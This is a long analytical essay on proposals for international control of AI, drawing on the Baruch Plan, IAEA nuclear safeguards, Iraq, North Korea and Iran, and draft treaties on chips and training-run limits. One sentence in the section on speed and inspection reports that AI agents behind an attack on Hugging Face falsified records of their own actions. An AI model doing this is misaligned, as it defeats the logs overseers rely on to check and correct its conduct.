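Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* draws a similar lesson from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Five recognised states had nuclear weapons when it was ratified, and four more have acquired them since. The paper argues that most American allies held back because they expected the United States to defend them, while those that doubted it, such as Israel, sought their own weapons. Miotti reads the same history differently, saying that people once called non-proliferation hopeless too and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Neither reading proves much, because nine nuclear states may be many or few depending on how many there would have been without the treaty, and fear of retaliation could explain why nobody has used the weapons. Free Beacon's account also allows that an institution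 could work if a great power supported it for its own reasons.

Chesterman and Hall propose a coalition of committed states, scientists, civil society groups and companies, with countries such as Britain, France, India, Japan and the Gulf states giving it momentum. They consider the United States and China indispensable in the long run but would start without them if necessary. Trager sees little hope at present of a binding treaty on the pace of AI and recommends a dedicated body to set standards. The coalition or the standards body could write common tests and train regulators, but neither could inspect a laboratory in California without American consent.

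If the great powers do join, they may weaken the institution from inside. When every member must agree, the least willing member can block any rule stricter than what it would have done anyway. Baerbock herself told the Geneva audience that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible". The Indian Express gives the example of cyberattacks. A UN group of government experts first met in 2004 and produced 11 voluntary norms in 2015. The next round of talks deadlocked over self-defence and the laws of war, after which Russia and the United States backed rival groups.

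Komaitis (2026) argues in *The Internet Had a North Star* that the lack of a common aim is a bigger obstacle to international control of AI than the voting rules. Democracies and autocracies have always disagreed about online censorship and surveillance, but the internet's architects agreed that networks everywhere should be able to connect. Governments have no such agreement about AI, which they see variously as a source of growth, a scientific tool and a weapon. If Komaitis is right, an agency with one narrow task that every government wants done would be more likely to succeed than a general one.

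Majority voting would let the UN act without the consent of reluctant members, but one objection is that autocracies vote too. In late November a committee of the General Assembly approved a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН*. Because abstentions do not count, about two fifths of the UN's members were enough to pass it. A critic could fairly ask whether such a majority should write rules for the world.

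The vote is weaker evidence than it first appears. Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026) lists Brazil and India among the supporters, as well as China, Egypt and Iran. The text is also mild, backing the UN as a place to discuss non-military AI and calling for respect for human rights at every stage of an AI system's life. The danger would be greater in an agency whose majority could decide which outputs of a model are harmful, because some governments would count criticism of themselves as harmful. An agency that dealt only with weapons and cyberattacks would give them less opportunity to do this.

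### Why international organisations go wrong

Even if states agree on a good treaty, the people who run the new agency may serve themselves or the agency rather than the public.

Roland Vaubel explained this with public choice theory, the branch of economics which assumes that politicians and officials pursue their own interests as other people do. In *A public choice approach to international organization*, Vaubel (1986) saw a built-in tendency towards "collusion at the expense of the citizens", with governments acting like a cartel. Citizens can compare the results of different governments' rules, and companies can move. That comparison disappears when governments all adopt the same rules together, and each government can blame the organisation for what people dislike. Vaubel also worried that bad cooperation would discredit and crowd out useful cooperation, such as agreements to remove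 barriers to trade.

The theory applies less neatly to AI. Competition between governments can reward good rules, but it can also reward a country for attracting developers with lax rules that leave its neighbours exposed to the risk. Supporters of an AI agency want to prevent that kind of competition. Whether common rules would amount to collusion depends on whom they protect.

In *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), the political scientists Barnett and Finnemore argued that international organisations often survive despite repeatedly producing bad results. Many of their colleagues had assumed that states would close any organisation that did not serve them. Barnett and Finnemore traced many of these failures to the fixed rules and specialised experts that also make bureaucracies useful. They used "pathology" for cases where an organisation's own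 culture defeats its stated mission, and described five ways this happens. The table gives their examples, with a possible equivalent for AI in the last column.

| Mechanism | Example from Barnett and Finnemore | What it might look like in an AI agency |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures become goals | UN officials hold elections in war-torn countries because an election marks success. In Bosnia the results ratified the ethnic cleansing that outsiders had come to prevent. | Inspectors count completed audits, whether or not the audits find anything. |
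| One rule for every place | In the Asian financial crisis the International Monetary Fund prescribed roughly the remedy it had used in Latin America, and later admitted that this had made matters worse. | The agency applies one test to a chatbot and to a system that runs a power grid. |
| Exceptions become normal | The UN refugee agency once insisted that refugees return home only safely and voluntarily. It gradually relaxed this, and involuntary returns increased. | A company gets one extension for a late safety report, and soon every company expects it. |
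| Staff stop hearing outsiders | World Bank economists described a Lesotho that suited the Bank's skills but bore little resemblance to the real country. Its projects there failed. | Machine learning experts overlook harms that a nurse or a bank clerk would notice. |
| Departments pull in different directions | In Bosnia, UN staff who wanted to protect civilians clashed with those who put neutrality first, and the UN's policies contradicted each other. | One department promotes access to AI while another tries to restrict it. |

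Barnett and Finnemore expected the first three problems to some degree in any bureaucracy. A vague mission, weak feedback and a strong professional culture make them worse, and an AI agency could easily begin with all three. "Keep AI safe" is a vague instruction, the agency's successes would be disasters that never happened, which nobody can count, and its experts would come from a small field. The writer in The Dossier predicted that the people asking for international control would end up staffing the agency, because experts who disagreed would refuse to join. A narrow mandate, published results and regular outside reviews would reduce these risks but also make the agency slower.

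The theory identifies tendencies, and its authors did not offer the cases as a statistical test. They knew of no study of the third mechanism in international organisations, and borrowed the idea from a study of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. They also reported a different explanation from the political scientist Robert Keohane, that international organisations often adopt bad policies because they are weak, not because they are independent. In his view, members who disagree or don't want the organisations to succeed leave them a choice between "the bad and the awful".

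The two explanations imply opposite remedies. Member states should supervise the staff more closely if the staff have drifted from their mission, but closer supervision will make things worse if member states have kept the staff from doing their job.

### Speed and inspection

Critics argue that any treaty will be out of date when it comes into force, because AI abilities change every few months and treaties take years. Their best evidence is the eleven years that UN experts spent on voluntary norms for cyberattacks. In response, IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* cites institutions that governments created quickly under pressure: the International Energy Agency, after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and the Financial Action Task Force, set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. Both began as small groups of mostly rich countries, so they support Chesterman and Hall's plan for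 a coalition better than a plan for a universal agency.

A treaty can also set out only a purpose and a procedure, leaving technical staff to revise the tests as models improve. Member states of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, already update its radio rules at regular conferences. But rules that change every few months would need a permanent staff with wide discretion, and Barnett and Finnemore's theory gives reason to worry about such a staff.

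A more technical objection is that AI would be hard to inspect. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) pointed out that nobody can make a nuclear weapon without special materials such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which leave distinctive traces that inspectors can detect in tiny amounts. AI is mostly software, has many ordinary uses and spreads easily when developers publish their models. Afina and Lewis concluded that nuclear-style inspection would fail. They preferred to draw on other institutions, including the US Food and Drug Administration for product approval and the UN climate panel for evidence.

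They also wrote in 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. The security incidents of 2026 have weakened that claim but not settled the question, because the attacks did limited damage. The argument about inspection does not depend on that claim.

Miotti replies that inspectors should look at the hardware. Almost all the most advanced AI chips come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, which depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. The data centres that train frontier models use as much power as small cities. The Federation of American Scientists followed the construction of one such data centre in the United Arab Emirates using freely available satellite images.

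A satellite can show that a data centre exists, but not whether the computers inside are training a new model or running an old one. To get round this, Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* proposes that manufacturers stop making chips that can train frontier models and make only chips that run approved ones. As the older chips went out of use, a secret project would find it harder and harder to assemble enough of them. The researchers behind the plan say that training a model well beyond the current frontier takes hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. Throughout that time, a cheat would have to convince the world that the chips were doing something else.

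The two sides are partly talking about different things. Inspectors have a fair chance of finding a very large training run, but little chance of finding every copy of a finished model or every person who misuses one. Counting chips would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, for example, because it came from agents that already existed. Checking the logs might not have been enough either, since Trager reports that the agents found a way to falsify the records of their actions. Miotti also admits that inspecting hardware may work only for a limited period. Better algorithms and smaller chips could within a few years make dangerous projects too small to find.

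### The fear of world government

The economist Bryan Caplan was more afraid of an effective international institution than of the weak or badly run one described in the objections so far. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophes, he warned that exaggerated fears of disaster could lead people to accept a world government, which could then become totalitarian. He estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more. In an extract on Econlib (2008), he said that anyone who wants countries to unite against threats to humanity should consider whether unification "is the greater threat".

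Caplan explained his reasoning in a post on Econlib (2005). A totalitarian regime lasts only if each generation of leaders chooses successors who believe in it. While free countries exist, future leaders may lose faith if the regime lets them learn from abroad, but the country falls behind if it isolates them. A world government would have no free rivals and so would not face this problem. Caplan therefore saw danger in movement towards world government and in any technology that helps a regime manage succession. AI could be such a technology if it let rulers monitor the loyalty of every official.

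The Cato Institute article adds that people can escape a bad national government by moving abroad, but could not escape a bad world government. The owner of the world's only superintelligence might be just as hard to escape, even if that owner were not a government.

Caplan's 5 per cent is a guess, as he more or less admitted, and he wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over the danger. For totalitarianism to last, 80,000 Hours writes in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a regime would first have to dominate a large part of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change. Hughes (2008) argued in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks* that government carries risks, but so does anarchy. Caplan's argument also applies to the alternatives, because one company or country with uncontested control of superintelligence would have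 no rivals either.

How far his warning applies to AI depends on the agency's powers. Chesterman and Hall say that their agency "would not be world government for AI", and a body that collects evidence and publishes tests clearly is not one. A body that could shut down data centres in any country against its government's wishes would be much closer to one. Even a modest agency might acquire such powers after a crisis, because governments are least careful about what they hand over when they are frightened.

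### Designing an institution against both fears

People who fear a weak institution want surprise inspections, automatic penalties and no veto, while those who fear a strong one want governments to be able to refuse, leave and overrule the staff. Each group sees almost all of the other's safeguards as defects. A commentary for the Hudson Institute argued that if the alarmists are right about AI and rely on an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, "we're already doomed". Someone with Caplan's worries might find the same agency reassuring because it cannot force a great power to do anything.

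A simple formula shows where the two fears collide. A state will keep an agreement if the punishment it can expect for cheating is greater than the gain:

p × q × S > G

Here p is the chance that inspectors detect a breach, q is the chance that someone punishes a breach once it is known, S is what the state loses if punished and G is what it gains by cheating. Suppose, for illustration, that G is 10, S is 40 and p is 0.9, which is very good inspection. If states punish half of the breaches they know about, the expected punishment is 0.9 × 0.5 × 40 = 18, which is more than 10, so a state does better by complying. If they punish only one in five, it falls to 0.9 × 0.2 × 40 = 7.2, and the state does better by cheating.

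Inspectors raise p, but a veto lowers q, and in this example better inspection cannot make up for the veto. Even perfect detection would bring the expected punishment only to 8. With p at 0.9, q has to be above about 0.28. The members could instead make the punishment harsher, but with q at 0.2 it would have to rise from 40 to about 56, and a country with a veto is unlikely to agree to that.

The other way to secure compliance is to reduce the gain. Miotti tries to do this by persuasion. If a government came to believe that superintelligence would escape its control, G might drop below 7.2, and the government would comply even with the veto in place. A government that expects superintelligence to make it unbeatable will put G very high. It may also expect q and S to collapse once it has won, because nobody would dare to punish it. Punishment would then have to come while the forbidden project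 was still under way.

To raise q against the United States or China, an institution would need the power to act over their objections, and Caplan gives reasons to fear that power. One compromise is to separate inspection from punishment. Inspectors would publish their findings, and each member government would decide whether to cut off trade, chips or market access. No central body could then coerce anyone, but q would depend on how many governments were willing to lose business with the world's two largest economies.

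## The Baruch Plan to put atomic energy under UN ownership

In 1946 the United States offered to hand the atomic bomb and the industry behind it to a new body under the United Nations. This is still the only serious attempt to give an international institution ownership of a dangerous technology, rather than a right to inspect it. The offer failed, mainly because neither the Americans nor the Soviets would give up power first.

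On 24 January 1946, less than six months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the General Assembly created a UN Atomic Energy Commission without a dissenting vote, as Wu (1972) recounts in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress. A US government committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, asked five consultants to help prepare the American position. David Lilienthal, who ran the government-owned Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group. The other members were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, and three business executives. On 16 March they finished what became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

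### Why inspection alone would fail

The consultants first tried to make inspection work. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) concluded unanimously that inspection could not work as long as nations were free to develop atomic energy and merely promised not to make bombs.

The consultants' main difficulty was that a power programme and a bomb programme use mostly the same mines, factories and reactors. An inspector who found a uranium mine would have learned almost nothing, because the mine would be illegal only if its owner intended to make bombs. Guarding a single uranium enrichment plant against theft would take an estimated 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as instruments, and keep track of where scientists worked. The consultants expected Americans to resent this as much as anyone.

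The consultants also did not think a pure inspectorate could stay competent. Inspectors cannot look for a type of factory they have never heard of, and in a new field they would soon know less than the people they were watching. Good scientists would not want the job, and the consultants thought it would attract the sort of men who had joined Prohibition enforcement squads in America. Every government would also suspect its rivals of cheating, which would give it a reason to start a secret programme of its own.

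### What the Authority would have owned

The consultants proposed to take all dangerous work away from nations. An Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, and run the mines and refineries. It would also own the plants that enriched uranium and the reactors that made plutonium. Only the Authority would do research on atomic explosives, so that nobody else could surprise it with a new kind of bomb.

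This arrangement would make cheating much easier to recognise. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other uranium mine is a violation, and inspectors don't have to judge what its owner intends. The approach depended on the physical fact that nobody could make a bomb without uranium, which limited what the Authority had to control.

Everything else would stay in national or private hands, some of it under licence. Hospitals and universities could use radioactive materials and small reactors. Companies could run power stations on fuel that the Authority had "denatured" by mixing in substances that made it useless for bombs. The consultants estimated that about half of all atomic power could come from such stations. If the Authority suspected a secret site that it had no right to enter, it would have to present its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the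 government for access. This procedure was meant to restrain the Authority, but it would also have given a government that was cheating time to hide the evidence.

Barnard and colleagues did not expect the Authority to defend its plants against the host country. They proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among nations, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would have similar ones within reach and could start arming at the same time. The Authority would therefore protect other nations mainly by giving them warning. Barnard and colleagues said little about punishment, which they left to other nations, acting alone or together.

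Two of the technical assumptions proved wrong. Denaturing never worked as the consultants had hoped, and prospectors later found uranium in places where nobody had expected it in 1946. An Authority built on this design would have needed far more inspection than its designers intended. The designers had expected to keep redrawing the line between safe and dangerous work, but any institution would have struggled to take a power station back from a country that had come to depend on it.

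### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's reply

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants, and he changed their plan before announcing it on 14 June 1946.

Baruch's main addition was a demand for penalties "as immediate and certain in their execution as possible" for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants, according to the speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). Under his plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect an offender. Baruch reasoned that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, which left no time for a long debate. Some delegates privately thought the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*.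 After mining executives lobbied his team, Baruch also gave up the demand for ownership of the mines and asked instead for a vaguer "dominion" over raw materials.

The consultants had left open when America would stop making bombs. Baruch said it would stop, and dispose of the bombs it had, only after the control system was working and the punishments were in place.

The idea of stages predated Baruch. Acheson's committee had made the reluctant consultants add a section on them. One member, the science adviser Vannevar Bush, pointed out that the United States was sending its soldiers home while the Soviet Union kept its large armies, so giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviets stronger.

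Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June by proposing the opposite order. States would first sign a ban on making and using atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Committees would work out how to supervise the ban, and the veto would stay.

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | The Authority surveys and takes control of uranium and thorium everywhere | States ban atomic weapons, and the United States destroys its bombs |
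| Later steps | The United States shares its knowledge in stages and finally gives up its bombs | Committees design supervision and the exchange of scientific information |
| Punishment | Penalties fixed in the treaty, with no veto | National laws, and Security Council action subject to the veto |
| Who takes the risk in between | The Soviet Union, which reveals its resources while America is still armed | The United States, which has disarmed before anyone can check for a Soviet bomb |

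### The vote and the collapse

The two governments moved slightly closer in the autumn. In October a Soviet scientific adviser warned his superiors that their country seemed to oppose verification of any kind, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In November Joseph Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. By December Gromyko was willing to let inspectors make routine decisions by majority vote.

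On 30 December the Commission adopted a report based on Baruch's principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946), an article in the New York Herald Tribune, was too optimistic in describing the veto over punishments as the only major disagreement left. In his comments on the Commission's report, Gromyko called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" because it would let outsiders interfere in a country's economy. The Soviets later accepted periodic inspections of declared sites but offered almost nothing for finding secret ones.

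The Commission had no power to impose the plan, and the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council. In May 1948 the Commission admitted an impasse, and that summer the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving the Commission's reports. The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, more than a year after the negotiators had given up, and they formally suspended the talks that November.

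### Why the plan failed

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies the Baruch Plan for lessons about technologies such as AI. It calls the plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each probably enough to produce it.

The order of disarmament in Baruch's plan gave the United States what Zaidi and Dafoe call a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have stopped partway through, having learned where Soviet uranium lay and given up very little. They blame Baruch for this, but the consultants had also put raw materials first and had assured Americans that the United States would keep its advantage if the plan broke down. This order made the plan safe enough for Washington but dangerous for Moscow. Gromyko's plan had the same fault, except that the risk fell on Washington.

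The timetable also gave the Soviet government a reason to refuse. The consultants expected the American monopoly to end within five to twenty years in any case, and they expected the transition to take years too. If the Soviet Union could build its own bomb in about the same time, it had little reason to make concessions in return for an American promise to disarm at the end of the transition.

Soviet leaders had good reason to fear a Western majority. The control body would have decided by majority vote, and Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) argues that the United States clearly had the majority. The December vote supports this, since every member except Poland and the Soviet Union itself sided with the Americans. An Authority with these members would have struggled to convince the Soviets that it was impartial, even if its engineers were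 fair. Still, the ten votes are weak evidence that most states welcomed the loss of sovereignty, because nine of the ten had no bombs to give up. Similarly, most signatories of the 2026 Call for Control have no frontier developer.

The dispute over the veto probably mattered less than it seemed. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the only serious penalty for a great power would have been the threat of war, and a country willing to fight the Soviet Union would hardly have waited for the Security Council's permission. Baruch therefore spent much of his bargaining effort on removing the veto, which would have made punishment only slightly more likely.

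The United States was also reluctant. Six weeks after Baruch's speech, Congress forbade the government to share information on the industrial uses of atomic energy until both houses declared that effective safeguards existed. By then, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the administration had lost any hope it had had of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. The American stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949.

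In August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his terms, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. Spies helped the programme, and a Wilson Center account describes how its scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, asked Soviet intelligence for technical information and assessed what Klaus Fuchs and others supplied. Espionage made American secrets less valuable in negotiations and gave Americans another reason for distrust, but it does not explain why the Soviets wanted a bomb.

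Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb project and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up the American weapons. Gromyko had an interest in making his own refusals look inevitable. But if he was right, changing the order of the stages would not have saved the plan, though a fairer sequence might have shown which government was bluffing.

### How far the lessons apply to AI

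Zaidi and Dafoe draw nine lessons from these years. The most encouraging is that ideas that normally seem naive can become official policy when a technology is frightening enough and ordinary politics appears to have failed. They also warn that support for such ideas can be shallow and cynical. They admit that a single case cannot show how often such plans fail.

The closest parallel with AI is that the leading country has a temporary advantage and wants to keep it until it can trust the others. Amodei's plan for a slower pace, which would keep China behind, has the same structure. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, called the Baruch Plan a way to preserve the American monopoly, and a Chinese state newspaper made a similar objection to Amodei's plan.

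However, the American lead in AI is much smaller than the nuclear lead was in 1946, when the Soviet Union had no bomb. The best Chinese models are not far behind the American ones, and a transition lasting several years could easily outlast such a lead. But near-equality may also help, because rivals with similar systems can take similar steps on the same day. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear arsenals in 1972, when both had large ones. *Cold War to Code War*, published by ControlAI, the campaign group that Miotti founded, treats those limits as evidence that even bitter rivals can cooperate.

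The largest difference between atomic energy in 1946 and AI today is private ownership. In 1946 the American government owned the plants it was offering to transfer. Today it would first have to buy or seize the leading AI companies, or force them to sell. Baruch's retreat over the mines suggests that the companies would resist strongly, because his opponents were defending a much smaller industry.

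AI has also had no equivalent of Hiroshima. Everyone in the 1946 talks knew what an atomic bomb did to a city, while the AI attacks of 2026 injured nobody. Zaidi and Dafoe expected AI's accident risks to seem subtle or fantastic by comparison. The break-in at Hugging Face has made them seem less fantastic, but it was far less shocking than the bombing that made UN ownership respectable for a few months, and even the bombing did not lead to an agreement.

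The consultants' best idea, to ban the activity itself so that nobody has to prove a motive, would be useful for AI. A treaty could forbid any training run above a certain size outside an international facility, and advanced chips might take the place of uranium as the scarce material. But a finished model can be copied, unlike a kilogram of plutonium. Safe uses are also much harder to separate from dangerous ones, because the same model can write a bank's software or break into its systems. Safeguards built into a model that anyone can download have the same weakness as denatured fuel, since a skilled user may be able to remove them.

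Zaidi and Dafoe add that a nuclear power gains little from more bombs once it can be sure of retaliating. They see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having. If they are right, a country would give up more by accepting a permanent limit on AI than by capping a large nuclear arsenal, and its rivals could gain more by cheating.

Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a powerful monopoly on AI. Governments did something similar with atomic energy in 1957, when they founded the International Atomic Energy Agency, which was much weaker than the body Baruch had proposed, and let nuclear-armed countries keep their bombs.

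## Weapons inspectors and the proposal for an "IAEA for AI"

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert civilian uranium or plutonium to make them. The agency owns none of the mines and plants that Baruch's Authority would have run. Supporters of an international AI agency often name the IAEA as their model, and President Stubb prefers it as the model for the institution in the Call for Control.

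### From a suggestion to a draft agreement

The idea became prominent with OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a statement by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They expected that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for any project above a certain level of capability or compute. The authority would inspect systems, require audits, test whether companies met safety standards and restrict how they deployed and secured their models. Companies could first adopt some of the rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then impose them. The authority would not regulate smaller models, and each country would decide what an AI may say.

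This authority would be stronger than the real IAEA, whose inspectors report what they find but cannot restrict how a country runs its reactors. Even so, Altman and his colleagues did not want it to stop superintelligence. They thought doing so would require something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, have since proposed a halt to AI development that could last for decades. People could go on using existing models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an Executive Council to govern the halt, consisting at first of only the United States and China. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, check what their owners do with them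 and police research. Each council member could veto the body's decisions. In an emergency, the body's director-general could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it.

The draft limits training runs by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, they use. States would ban any run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve it in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. The ban is strict even by 2025 standards, since it would have covered the V3 model, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

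To apply these limits, inspectors must know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in facilities it had declared to the technical body. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Large data centres could stay where they were and remain private. Governments would update their register of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

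The figure of 16 follows from how long that many chips would take to reach the two thresholds. In training, an H100 can realistically perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. They would need a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring starts, and two years to reach 10²⁴, where the ban starts. An unregistered owner could therefore train a model large enough to require monitoring, but training one large enough to be banned would be impractical.

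At declared sites, inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun work the owners had reported. They could also insist on slow connections between chips, because chips exchange much more data when training a model than when running one. If no method gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

A government that suspected a secret site could ask for a challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours. The Executive Council would have to approve it by consensus, so the United States could block an inspection in Nevada and China could block one in Xinjiang. To partly make up for this, Scher and colleagues would have both governments run their own intelligence efforts and give them access to everything the technical body learns. They would also have member states protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

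Scher and colleagues start from the warning in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the book's website, describes a different structure, an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-seat council. Five seats would go to the permanent members of the Security Council. A majority could order a challenge inspection. As a last resort, member states could use sabotage or military force to stop a forbidden project.

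### How inspectors count uranium

Both drafts borrow heavily from nuclear safeguards, the IAEA's system of checks. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country without nuclear weapons declares all its nuclear material and the sites that hold it. Inspectors then audit the material much as an accountant audits a warehouse:

expected stock = opening stock + receipts − shipments

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg. It should end the year with 520 kg. If inspectors measure 517 kg, the missing 3 kg may be stuck in the pipes, the instruments may be slightly wrong, or somebody may have taken it.

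The IAEA judges how much a gap matters by comparing it with the "significant quantity", roughly the amount a country could make one bomb from. This is 8 kg of plutonium or, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235. Some weapons experts think a skilled designer would need much less. Accounting becomes less reliable as plants get bigger. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, 80 kg could go missing undetected, which is ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also use seals and surveillance. Scher and colleagues quote IAEA figures of more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

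The agency also has timeliness goals for how soon inspectors should notice a diversion. The goal is one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which a country could quickly turn into a weapon. It is three months for plutonium still in spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium.

Nuclear inspection takes many people. IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2025 and visited over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. The agency drew conclusions about 179 states.

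### Iraq and North Korea

Checking a country's declaration is of little use if its government leaves things out. Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in the 1980s inspectors regularly visited its Tuwaitha research centre and confirmed that the declared material was there. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. They discovered that Iraqi scientists had spent years trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. Iraq had not shown those buildings to the earlier inspectors, who in practice had no right to search them. Afina and Lewis, who otherwise call the IAEA's safeguards "extraordinarily successful", name Iraq in the late 1980s as the exception.

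The IAEA's board responded in 1997 by approving a model for an Additional Protocol. A country that adopts it tells the agency more about its nuclear industry and lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice. The inspectors can wipe surfaces there and test the dust for uranium or plutonium. By June 2025 such agreements covered 144 states, but they are voluntary and Iran has not ratified one.

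By then inspectors had used laboratory analysis to disprove North Korea's account of its plutonium production. In 1992 the government said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Samples from its plant showed that it had separated plutonium several times, so it probably had more than it admitted. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites that American satellites had photographed. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty.

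The agency reported the case to the Security Council, which asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. In 1994 the United States negotiated a freeze on plutonium production, and inspectors monitored it for eight years. After that deal broke down, North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and left the treaty the next month. It tested a bomb in October 2006, fourteen years after inspectors had caught its false declaration.

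The International Atomic Energy Agency had learned from its failure in the 1980s, but its correct assessment of Iraq in 2003 did not prevent a war. On 7 March the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that three months of inspections had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies claimed that it had, and invaded thirteen days later. American investigators then searched the country and concluded that the programme had ended in 1991.

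### Iran

In 2002 Iranian dissidents revealed that Iran was secretly building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Inspectors investigated, and in 2006 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council, which ordered it to suspend enrichment and later imposed sanctions. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, credits the sanctions with starting the talks that produced the Iran nuclear deal of 2015. Iran agreed to extensive inspections and to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, and in return other governments lifted sanctions. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, puts Iran's breakout time under the deal, the time it would need to make a bomb once it had decided to, at about a year.

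President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018. His administration argued that the deal gave Iran too much and that its inspections were weak, which supporters disputed. Iran then began to exceed the limit, according to Vindobona's *IAEA Urges Iran* (2025), and eventually enriched uranium to 60 per cent, close to the roughly 90 per cent needed for weapons.

Before the bombing of June 2025, the IAEA last estimated Iran's stock of uranium enriched to about 60 per cent at 440.9 kg, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. That stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, which would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further, counting one "significant quantity" of 25 kg per weapon.

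On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant in Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day and they never got there (Weiss 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access*). The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. By the end of the month the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety.

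The Iranian news site Tabnak published a Persian text of the IAEA's November 2026 report, which describes the attempts to send inspectors back to Iran. In July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, and the Iranian foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume, and on 19 November the IAEA (2025) announced that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites. A day later the agency's board demanded more information, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void. A second war began on 28 February 2026.

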